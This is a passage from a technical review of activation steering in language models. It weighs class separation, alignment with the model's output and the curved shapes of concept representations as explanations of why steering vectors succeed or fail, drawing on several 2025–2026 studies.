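Braun examined the individual differences Δᵢ in Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, using 250 pairs to build each steering vector and 500 other questions to test it. Datasets whose differences pointed in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Both relationships were statistically significant.

About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. For the six most steerable datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. For the six least steerable, it was around half, and with some kinds of prompt the average effect was negative.

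Braun also checked whether the failures came from differences in magnitude. If some inputs needed much stronger steering than others, one steering strength could not suit them all. This explanation is unlikely, because the lengths of the Δᵢ varied by a similar proportion in steerable and unsteerable datasets. However, averaging the Δᵢ into a steering vector lost more of their length in the less steerable datasets. A typical Δᵢ was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

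These proportions can be converted into angles between v and the individual differences Δᵢ. The length of v equals the average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between Δᵢ and v. If all the differences are about equally long, the average cosine is the length of v divided by the length of a typical difference. When a typical difference is twice as long as v, the average cosine is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees. When it is four times as long, the average cosine is 0.25, or about 76 degrees. Under complete variability collapse, every Δᵢ would equal v and the angle would be zero, so even the behaviours that steer best in this model are far from collapse.

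The differences can agree closely without producing a better steering vector. Some of the seven kinds of prompt that Braun compared added an instruction or worked examples, which made the differences agree much more. With an instruction and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough to determine the direction for most datasets. Yet the vectors from these prompts steered no better than the others. Adding the same instruction to every positive prompt probably shifts all the activations in the same way, which raises agreement without improving the representation of the behaviour. Agreement can therefore help to compare behaviours under one kind of prompt, but it is a poor guide to which prompt to use.

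Vectors for the same behaviour also differed between kinds of prompt, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But datasets that steered well with one kind of prompt tended to steer well with the others. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour.

### Why one shift fails when classes overlap

The discriminability index d′ also predicted steering success in Braun's 36 datasets. It is the distance between the class means, in standard deviations, along the line joining them. The positive and negative activations formed two separate groups on this line in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

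A steering vector adds the same shift to every activation, which suits two separate classes but not two overlapping ones. Suppose both classes are Gaussian and d′ is 1. About 16% of the negative examples already lie beyond the positive mean. A shift by the distance between the means pushes these examples further out, but leaves 31% of the negative examples short of the midpoint. A larger shift would carry more of them across, but it would also push the 16% even further from the positive class. When d′ is 4, almost no negative examples start beyond the positive mean, and a shift by the distance between the means leaves only about 2% short of the midpoint.

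Overlap along the line can also mean that the direction differs between examples, which could explain anti-steerable inputs. For example, the change from the undesired to the desired answer might be +1 along some direction for 70% of the questions and −1 for the other 30%. The average difference is +0.4, so steering moves every activation by +0.4, which is the wrong way for 30% of the questions even though the average effect is positive. Tan and colleagues had traced part of the unreliability to bias from the answer labels, and Braun treats that bias as one case of this more general variation in direction.

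The obvious remedy is to make the shift depend on the activation it changes. Braun points out that this more flexible intervention can fit more complicated representations but can also overfit a few hundred training examples.

Braun repeated the measurement along two other directions, each learned by a standard linear classifier trained to tell the classes apart. Datasets whose classes overlapped along the steering vector now separated completely or almost completely. However, the classifiers were scored on the same 1,000 activations they had learned from, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few points, a linear boundary can nearly always separate any labelling, even a random one. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model distinguishes the answers clearly and that the steering vector merely points the wrong way. Activations held back from training would be a fairer test.

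### Easy to tell apart but far from collapsed

Bhattarai and Alhanai counted the variance in all directions, and Braun counted only the variance along the steering vector. The two measures can disagree enormously. Take two classes in 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of σ in every dimension, and put their means 4σ apart. The discriminability index is

d′ = 4σ / σ = 4

A boundary halfway between the means would classify 98% of the examples correctly. The total variance of each class, however, is 4,096σ², so

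CDNV = (4,096σ² + 4,096σ²) / (2 × 16σ²) = 256

Collapse would bring the CDNV close to zero. With this kind of noise, the means would have to be 640 standard deviations apart for the CDNV to fall even to 0.01. Steering requires far less separation, because at a d′ of 4 it already moves nearly all source examples across the midpoint.

The general relationship between the two measures is simple. Splitting the variance into the part along the steering vector and the part at right angles to it gives

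CDNV = 1/d′² + W / (2‖v‖²)

where W is the variance of both classes at right angles to the vector. A low CDNV therefore guarantees a high d′. A CDNV of 0.01, for example, means that d′ is at least 10. The reverse does not hold, because W can be as large as one likes without affecting d′.

Trained networks do show this combination of a small first term and a large second one. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) studied image encoders trained without class labels. It measured directional CDNV, which is the variance of a class along the line between two class means, divided by the squared distance between those means. When both classes have the same variance along the line, directional CDNV equals 1/d′². It fell sharply during training even where ordinary CDNV stayed large, because training without labels gave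 the encoders no pressure to discard differences within a class.

Language models do not learn from labels such as "honest" and "dishonest" during pretraining either, so a similar pattern is plausible for behaviours. In that case, d′ should predict steering better than CDNV, because the second term would be mostly noise from unrelated content. Nobody has compared the two measures on the same models and datasets. A high d′ also does not guarantee that steering will work, since the model must use the direction when it produces its answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes factual concepts that a nonlinear probe can read from a middle layer where steering has no effect.

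### Choosing the layer

The same geometry can help decide which layer to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for dataset by subtracting each dataset's average, which leaves only the differences between layers. The signal-to-noise ratio still had a linear correlation of 0.74 with steerability, but the rank correlation was lower, at 0.56. The ratio therefore tends to be higher in layers that steer well, but it does not reliably rank the layers.

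Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, turned this idea into a search method. Rank-1 steering adds a single vector, as in the standard recipe. They argue that a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, because the best layer and strength differ from concept to concept. An experiment that uses one layer for every concept can therefore make a steerable concept look unsteerable. This criticism applies in principle to Braun's use of layer 13, but Tan and colleagues had already repeated the search for the best layer on their worst datasets and nearly always arrived at the same one.

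Robertson and colleagues tested 20 concepts, including hedging, sycophancy and a fondness for nautical terms. From a short definition of each concept, GPT-5 generated five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions. Combining every pair with every question gave 500 activation differences per layer. The researchers measured the average cosine between these differences at the last token of the prompt and ranked the layers by it. An automatic search then tried up to 50 combinations of layer and steering strength, using either all layers or only the 15 best-ranked ones. A judge model scored the generated text for the concept and for coherence.

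Restricting the search cut the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best score by about 40%, from 13.7 to 8.2. Some of that reduction would come from searching any 15 layers instead of up to 80. The best score changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average, which is better evidence for the ranking because it means the restricted search rarely excluded the good layers. The restriction noticeably lowered the best score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

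Robertson and colleagues also asked why some concepts remained difficult even in their best layers. They measured granularity, the ratio of how well the differences agreed within one question to how well they agreed overall. Granularity is high when the five prompt pairs for each question agree on a direction but that direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46.

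The question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction and the prompt pair for 16%. The rest came from specific combinations of the two. Sycophancy and humour depended strongly on the question in all three models, while hallucination and moralising were more stable. Better prompts can reduce disagreement between prompt pairs, but when questions need different directions, a single vector can only be a compromise. These results come from generated text, so they extend the evidence beyond multiple-choice answers. They do not test variability collapse, because Robertson and colleagues measured how closely directions agreed, not how spread out the classes were.

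### The angles between directions

Neural collapse also implies that the angles between class means should be as wide as possible. This applies to mutually exclusive classes, such as the labels of an image. Steering vectors usually represent concepts that can occur together, such as honesty and caution in an answer. When concepts vary independently, good separation puts their vectors at right angles.

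Luthra and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose concepts A and B each divide the examples in half, independently of each other, so each class of A contains both classes of B. If B's vector had a component along A's, the difference between the B classes would add spread inside each A class along A's vector, and d′ for A would fall. By this reasoning, if the two vectors have equal length, the cosine between them is at most 2/d′ in absolute value. A d′ of 4 guarantees an angle of at least 60 degrees, and a d′ of 20 guarantees at least 84. Steering one of two very well separated concepts would therefore barely move the activation along the other's vector.

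However, wide angles do not make steering easier. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For each refusal-related feature they selected, they found the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with the feature's crowding, which is its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

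Crowded features, those with many neighbours pointing in similar directions, needed less steering strength. This relationship was strongest in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the rank correlation was −0.546. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the neighbours. Adding a feature also pushes the activation along every direction that points partly the same way, so if the neighbours promote refusal too, their effects add up. Consistent with this explanation, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times more aligned with the average refusal direction than those of features that were hard to steer.

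The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B, and did not order the responsive features in Qwen 3 8B. The experiments cover only refusal, but they show that features that are easier to steer can be harder to steer precisely. In the idealised classifier, the simplex arrangement kept steering from changing the scores of uninvolved classes, whereas a crowded feature is easy to steer because its neighbours move with it. Khan and colleagues did not measure whether those neighbours changed anything besides refusal.

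Languages are closer to the exclusive classes of neural collapse, because a word usually belongs to only one language. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models (*When Language Representations Interact*, 2026). They used the tokens' unembedding vectors, rescaled so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Within each family, the four languages sat at the corners of a shape like a tetrahedron, which was roughly perpendicular to the direction that represents the family.

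The tetrahedron is weak evidence for the simplex arrangement. Any four points not in one plane form a tetrahedron, but neural collapse requires a regular one. Marinov and colleagues report that more similar languages lie closer together, so the edges are unequal. The tetrahedron is also in the output vocabulary, whose geometry may differ from that of the hidden layers where researchers usually steer.

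Marinov and colleagues then added the language directions to the model's representation of a text. The odds of the target words shifted as intended, more or less steadily as the strength increased, but this gave little control over the generated text. Because the directions overlap, they warn that steering or filtering in one language may affect related ones. A safety filter made for English, for instance, may partly carry over to Spanish. They did not measure how steering between two languages affects a third, so the predicted side effects remain untested.

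### What researchers have and have not measured

Nearly all the direct evidence concerns variability collapse, and it is relative. Bhattarai and Alhanai report correlations for the signal-to-noise ratio but not its typical size, so there is no known CDNV value below which steering becomes reliable. They also average their outcome over the questions in a dataset. Neither they nor Braun tested whether an activation's distance from its class mean predicts the effect of steering on that input.

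Researchers could test the simplex arrangement on mutually exclusive behaviours, such as answering, hedging and refusing. They would compare the angles between the behaviours' class means with the side effects of steering from one behaviour to another.

Testing for classifier alignment requires comparing the steering vector with the direction that changes the output. Neither Bhattarai and Alhanai nor Braun made this comparison. In a middle layer, it would have to account for the later layers.

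Under the nearest-mean rule, if an input starts at the negative mean, the model's answer should switch at a steering strength of 0.5, halfway to the positive mean. This would be easy to check because the standard experiment already records the answers at that strength, but the usual analysis reduces them to a slope, which does not show where the switch occurs.

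## The case that alignment with the output matters more than separation

The studies of class separation left out classifier alignment, which is the property of neural collapse that matters according to the output view. Even when two classes lie far apart in a layer, moving an activation from one to the other steers the model only if the rest of the model turns that movement into a different answer. Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* makes the most detailed case for this view.

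### Reading a hidden layer with the unembedding

A language model normally applies its unembedding only after the last layer. Activations have the same number of entries at every layer, so one can also apply it to an earlier activation, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This technique is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. For an activation h it gives the scores

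C(h) = W · norm(h)

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model performs just before its output.

Billa's main measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest of these scores at a given layer. For the prompt "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the correct token is "Thursday". Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing would give an A_lin near zero.

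A layer might contain the answer in a form that the unembedding cannot decode. To check for this at each layer, Billa trained a small two-layer network that adds a correction to h before the unembedding. The accuracy with this correction is A_mlp, and the probe gap is A_mlp − A_lin.

For five families of prompts (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies), A_lin stayed at zero up to layer 15 of Gemma's 26 layers, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The nonlinear probe often succeeded much earlier, reaching 91% accuracy on sequences at layer 5. On geography it reached 100%, while A_lin never exceeded 28%.

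Billa distinguishes three regimes:

| Regime | Nonlinear probe | Logit lens | Prediction for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | Fails | Fails | No method works |
| Present but not output-aligned | Succeeds | Fails | A difference of means fails, but other methods may work |
| Output-aligned | Succeeds | Succeeds | A difference of means works |

The probe gap does not prove that concepts in the middle regime are nonlinearly encoded, as Billa describes them. A layer could encode the answers linearly, but along different directions from those of the unembedding. The small network could learn to rotate them to match, and the gap would be just as large.

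### The test on 24 pairs of concepts

For each family, Billa picked one target answer, such as "9" for arithmetic. The steering vector was the mean activation of the prompts with that answer minus the mean activation of the others. Billa added this vector to the activations of the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose. Across layers, the rank correlation between A_lin and this rise was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the family. Both quantities grow with depth, which would produce some correlation by itself. After controlling for layer number, the linear correlation over all five families was 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer significant.

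Comparing concepts required more uniform material. Billa wrote 25 families with two single-token answers each, about 88 prompts per answer and consistent templates, and obtained steering results for up to 24 of them in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between a concept's highest A_lin at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

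| Concept | Highest A_lin | Largest rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| hot / cold | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| heavy / light | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |

A_lin in Qwen-1.5B predicted steering effects in Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85, so a researcher could screen concepts on a small model, using less compute.

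Opposites that come in degrees, such as hot and cold or heavy and light, all have a low A_lin in Gemma. This may mean that diffuse concepts are less aligned with the output. But A_lin counts a prompt as a success only if the expected word ranks above every other word, and a sentence about an object's weight may have many natural continuations besides "heavy".

### Separable at every layer, steerable only in late ones

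The strongest evidence against the separation view is that steering can fail even in layers where a linear classifier separates the classes well. Billa trained a logistic regression on the activations of each layer of Gemma-2-2B, and it was more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five original families. Yet steering in early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

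The 93% is less impressive than it looks, however, because the probe apparently had to separate prompts with the target answer from a far larger number of other prompts. A probe that always answered "other" would have been 88% accurate for arithmetic, 90% for geography and about 98% or more for the remaining three families.

The separation view is also a stronger claim than that some boundary exists. Billa did not measure CDNV or d′, and the class means might move apart in the same late layers where steering starts to work.

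For refusal, the one safety behaviour in Billa's study, class separation predicted the steering effect. Refusing has no single correct token, so Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful from 40 harmless prompts in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Across eight layers, this measure correlated with the steering effect at 0.945.

### Why alignment should matter

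Billa explains the role of alignment with an approximation. If d is the steering vector, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering adds the scores C(d) to the model's original scores. This makes the target token more likely if C(d) is high for it, but if C(d) is high for unrelated tokens, those become more likely instead.

Alignment with the output is a weaker form of classifier alignment. Let wₜ and wₛ be the unembedding rows for the target and source tokens. Full collapse makes the steering direction d parallel to wₜ − wₛ. If d were instead at right angles to wₜ − wₛ, steering would not raise the target's score relative to the source's (ignoring the rescaling), even if both classes had shrunk to single points, making CDNV zero. In the last layer, this can happen only if the model represents a distinction but does not use it to choose between the two tokens.

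The approximation does not depend on the length of the vector, because the rescaling makes C(d) the same for d and for 2d. But length seems to matter. Billa lists it for ten concepts, and it ranges from 2.4 for natural/artificial to 149 for arithmetic. Across these concepts, the rank correlation with the steering effect is 0.68 for length and 0.55 for A_lin. Ten concepts are too few to show which is the better predictor, but length, which is the distance between the class means, may account for part of what A_lin appears to explain.

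A theorem by Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, states how the two properties combine when a model classifies text. Let S* be the largest share of examples that any linear boundary through the origin can classify correctly. The model's accuracy cannot exceed S*. It reaches S* if two conditions hold:

- No other token scores higher than both labels.
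- The difference wₜ − wₛ is parallel to the direction that separates the classes best.

Separation therefore limits how well the model can do, and alignment determines how close it comes to that limit. A_lin mixes the two conditions. It can be zero because "the" outscores both "Europe" and "Asia", even if the difference between the two continents points in exactly the right direction.

### Separation comes early and alignment late

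Yang and colleagues measured class separability and alignment with the output in seven models on six classification datasets, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt. With examples, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, and alignment rose only afterwards. The examples made the models more accurate mainly by improving alignment, and hardly changed how separable the classes were.

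Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, repeated the measurement in Llama-3-8B on datasets of film review sentiment, news topics and question types. They measured separability by the accuracy of a linear probe, and alignment by the cosine similarity between an activation and the correct label's row in the unembedding. On all three datasets, separability peaked in the early to middle layers, while alignment sharpened only in the final ones. A layer of a language model can therefore have well-separated classes without classifier alignment.

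These measurements describe how the model arrives at its own answer, so they are only indirect evidence about steering. A second experiment by Choraria and colleagues is closer to steering. They averaged the change that worked examples make to the activations, added this average to the activation of a film review given without examples, and applied the unembedding directly. This is Billa's approximation without the rescaling. It gave the right label for up to about 86% of reviews, compared with about 95% when the model processed the examples normally.

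*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found a similar difference among the sparse autoencoder features used for steering. Some features respond to particular words in the input, others make the model produce particular words, and few do both. The researchers gave each feature an output score by amplifying it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking whether the words that the logit lens associates with it became more likely. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of intended words in steered text.

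Part of that gain is circular, because one steering trial is used to predict another and both are scored by counting the same words. But the filter also helped on AxBench, an independent benchmark of steering methods. With a lower threshold of 0.1, it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

### Where A_lin fails as a predictor

Much of the correlation across the 24 concepts comes from those that the logit lens cannot read at all. They have an A_lin near zero and a steering effect near zero, which makes any correlation look strong. Billa therefore repeated the analysis with only the concepts above 0.1:

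| Model | All controlled concepts | Only those with A_lin above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 concepts) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12 concepts) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10 concepts) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13 concepts) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14 concepts) |

With so few concepts, the values for Pythia and Gemma are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Billa associates the weaker results with smaller models, but Qwen-1.5B is the smallest of the five and has the highest value. For some models, A_lin is reliable for ruling out concepts but much less reliable for ranking the rest.

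Even and odd numbers are the clearest failure. Their A_lin in Gemma is moderate, yet steering towards "odd" has almost no effect. More than 13,000 tokens score higher than "odd" in C(d), so the steering vector does not point towards the word, and it is also very short. The logit lens can evidently give the right answer on individual prompts even when the difference between the two averages points elsewhere.

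In the discussion, Billa counts he/she as another failure, with a rise of only 0.012, and explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, leaving little room to rise. But the full results list a rise of 0.151 for the same pair, one of the largest. Plant/animal, which has the second-highest A_lin but a rise of 0.038, is a better example of a concept that steers less than predicted.

A_lin did not predict steerability across the original families (correlation 0.18, p = 0.54), which differ in the number of possible answers, the format of the prompts and the number of examples. Billa attributes this to those differences and built the controlled families to remove them. That is sound for isolating the role of geometry, but behaviours such as honesty and refusal also differ in all these ways, so someone who wants to know which of them will respond to steering faces the same uncontrolled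 differences.

Every test of A_lin also needs a single correct next token. Billa suggested adding up the probabilities of all tokens that fit the concept, or computing A_lin at each step of a longer answer, but did not test either systematically. A concept like caution has no obvious set of tokens that fit it, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues conceded the same difficulty for abstract concepts.

### Steering where the logit lens finds nothing

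The main difficulty for the output view is that some behaviours, including abstention, steer best in middle layers, where the logit lens shows none of the relevant words. Factual concepts showed the opposite pattern in Billa's work, where a vector for turning "London" into "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B but worked at layer 22.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that steering can work where the logit lens fails, which Nadaf had not expected. The study covers 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its past tense, in six models. Each task's steering vector is the mean activation after correct worked examples minus the mean activation without examples. These vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens could decode the answers only at layers 28 to 32.

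In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked even though the logit lens failed at every layer. The reverse happened in only 3. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10, so about half of these cases can be explained by the logit lens being an unsuitable way to read the layer. In the other 59 combinations, steering and the logit lens either both succeeded or both failed, so their results differ more on which layer to steer than on whether steering works.

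Billa's vector stands for one answer, such as "thin", while Nadaf's stands for an operation, such as "give the opposite", which should turn "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small". A vector can't do this by raising the score of a fixed set of tokens, because the right token changes with the input. Later layers must combine the vector with the input to produce the answer. Consistent with this, even highly effective task vectors gave incoherent lists of words when passed through the unembedding. Honesty is more like an operation than an answer, since the honest reply depends on the question.

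Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, separated the two mechanisms within one task. Language models often choose a tool, such as a calendar or a weather service, by writing its name. For each of 15 tools, the researchers averaged the model's activations over a few requests, then steered with the difference between two tools' averages. They then removed every component of this vector along the tool names' directions in the unembedding and rescaled the remainder to the original length.

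Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering vector aligned with the unembedding in three models. At the last layer, this left at most 2 successful switches among 210 pairs of tools. They also tested middle layers, chosen because the steering vector had its greatest advantage there over a vector that only raised the target name's score. At those layers, 92% to 100% of the switches still worked. Alignment with the unembedding was therefore essential at the last layer but almost irrelevant at the selected middle layers. At the strength they used, the unaltered vector still worked better at the last layer than at those middle layers.

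### Measuring alignment through the later layers

A defender of the output view can reply that the logit lens is the wrong tool for middle layers. It assumes that all layers share one coordinate system. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that this assumption holds near the output but often fails in earlier layers. The defender would instead trace how later layers transform the vector.

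The Jacobian does this for small changes. It is the matrix J of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation at the steered layer. Adding αv there changes the final activation by about αJv. Leaving out the rescaling, the target's logit then rises relative to the source's by about

α(wₜ − wₛ)·Jv

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so the later layers leave v unchanged. Suppose, in two dimensions, that wₜ − wₛ is (0, 1) and v is (1, 0). The logit lens predicts no effect. But if the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), each unit of steering strength adds 1 to the logit difference. To extend classifier alignment to a middle layer in the same way, one can check whether v is parallel to Jᵀ(wₜ − wₛ), the direction in that layer that changes the logit difference most.

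Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged J over a thousand texts and many positions in each. The resulting Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its output agreed with the logit lens in the last several layers, and it produced meaningful words in earlier layers where the logit lens did not.

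They also used the Jacobian lens to split concept vectors into two parts. Each vector was the activation for a request such as "Tell me about lightning" minus the average for 100 other concepts, much like an ordinary steering vector. One part was a combination of 16 Jacobian-lens directions, and the other was the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but using it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal magnitude.

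This is strong evidence for the output view in its broader form, at least for concepts that a model can name in one word. A signal-to-noise ratio includes the full length of the difference between means, even though most of that difference can be irrelevant to the answer.

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts can hide the effects of steering, because the Jacobian depends on the prompt and effects on different prompts can cancel. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) estimated how steering changes the values that a model's answers express. The standard deviation of the effect across questions was almost twelve times its mean, so an average near zero did not mean that steering had no effect. The linear approximation also broke down at the strengths where steering mattered.

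*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, the Jacobians of single layers had similar singular values on different prompts, so they stretched activations by similar amounts. But the later layers together may still send a given vector in different directions on different prompts. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a study of connecting image encoders to language models, some Jacobian directions could be used to identify what an image showed, but steering along them did not change the output at any strength.

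Computing J separately for each prompt would avoid the averaging, but it would make the output view nearly true by definition. For a single prompt, (wₜ − wₛ)·Jv is, up to the rescaling, the slope of the logit difference at zero steering strength, which is how steerable that input is for small changes. This slope would predict the effect of small steering strengths almost perfectly, but it would not explain why some behaviours have a large slope and others a small one. A Jacobian averaged over unrelated texts gives a prediction that could be wrong. Neither Billa nor Gurnee and colleagues tested that prediction against class separation on the same set of behaviours.

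## The case that concepts have shapes that clusters do not describe

The slope at zero steering strength describes only the first small step away from an activation, while the shape view concerns the rest of the path. During training, a model's later layers receive only the activations that real text produces, and these fill a small part of the space. If the activations for a concept lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves that part, and nothing in training determines what the later layers will do there. Tight classes don't solve this problem, because if every class shrank to a single point, the space between the points would be even emptier.

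At α = 1, steering moves an activation at the source mean to the target mean, where real activations lie, so the argument does not apply. The shape view predicts trouble at strengths between 0 and 1, at strengths above 1, and for activations that start anywhere other than the source mean.

### Seven days on a circle

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The activations form seven clusters, one per answer. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, published an illustrated summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that shows these clusters arranged in a rough circle. The output probabilities follow the same order. When the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than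 Thursday.

The angles between the days are far from those of a simplex. On a regular circle, the cosine between the centred means is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart, and −0.90 for days three apart. In a simplex of seven classes, it would be −0.17 for every pair.

If the circle has a radius of 1, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days to it are Tuesday and Wednesday, both 0.81 away, and the farthest is Saturday, at 1.22. The midpoint is therefore nearly as far from its nearest days as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

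If the model chose the nearest day, this path would produce the days in order. Tuesday would be nearest from 36% to 50% of the way along, and Wednesday from 50% to 64%. In the experiment, probability instead jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. This may be because real activations have more than two dimensions. Each day may have its own component in addition to its place on the circle, with equal angles between the components, as in a simplex. If each component is more than about half as long as the circle's radius, the nearest day changes directly from Monday to Thursday.

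In a perfect simplex, all steering would teleport like this, because moving from one class to another leaves the scores of the other classes unchanged. Teleportation is therefore a failure only if one expects steering to pass through the days in between. A second symptom is better evidence for the shape view. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens that are not days became more probable than any single day. The nearest-mean rule cannot produce this, since it always picks one of the seven days.

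The circle also causes trouble for inputs that start on other days, even when every cluster has zero width. Adding the full Monday-to-Thursday vector to a Saturday activation moves it to a point 2.2 times the circle's radius from the centre, where the nearest day is Friday. That is wrong whether the vector was meant to change the day to Thursday or to move it three days later, to Tuesday. Thursday becomes the nearest day only at a steering strength above about 2.2, by which point the activation is 4.5 times as far from the centre as any real one.

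### Steering along the curve

Manifold steering replaces the straight line with a curve fitted to real activations. For the days of the week it works as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each of the 49 questions, at layer 28 of 32, and reduce it to its 64 main directions of variation.
2. Average the activations that share a correct answer, which gives seven points.
3. Fit a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) that passes exactly through all seven. The order of the points comes from their angles in the two main directions.
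4. Move along the curve from the start day to the end day and, at each of 50 steps, replace the model's activation with the current point.

If h₀ and h₁ are the two class means, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s(u) is the activation at position u, the two kinds of path are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. The straight path corresponds to adding the difference of means with α = t to an activation that sits exactly on the source mean. Ordinary steering adds the vector to whatever activation the input produced, so the experiment leaves out the variation between inputs that makes steering unreliable in practice.

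To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities. At each step they computed the Bhattacharyya distance from the steered output to the nearest point on that curve. This distance is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. They also tested months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. These are the distances summed over the 50 steps:

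| Task | Straight path | Curved path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The relative improvement is similar in all four tasks, but the straight path's outputs are much less natural in some tasks than in others. For days, the path's average distance per step is only 0.019, which corresponds to an overlap of 98%. (An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 away from one that is entirely Monday.) The outputs are therefore close to natural along most of the path and unnatural only in a short stretch. For ages, the average is 0.27, so the outputs are unnatural along much of the path.

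The comparison is flawed because straight steering replaced the whole activation, whereas manifold steering replaced only the 64 main directions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. For the 49 questions about days, 64 directions can capture all the variation between prompts, so the difference should hardly matter. It could matter for the 909 questions about ages, where straight steering may have erased useful information.

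The researchers also ran a reverse test that does not assume the fitted curve. They chose outputs that move smoothly from one day to another and searched for activations that would produce them. The resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. In the same test on ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

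Following the curve matters most when the goal is an intermediate value, such as a moderate amount of something. Both methods start and end at essentially the same two means, so the curve adds little when the goal is only to get the answer "Thursday." One test used a grid of 25 unrelated words, whose layout the model had to learn from the prompt. Steering along a fitted surface shifted the horizontal position without changing the vertical one.

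The separation view and the shape view make opposite predictions about distant classes. If all seven clusters are equally wide, Monday and Thursday are 2.2 times better separated than Monday and Tuesday, so on the separation view the Monday-to-Thursday vector should steer better. On the shape view it should steer worse, because its path runs up to 0.78 away from the circle, compared with up to 0.10 for the path to Tuesday. The published distances are averages over many pairs, so they do not show how the damage grows with the distance between days.

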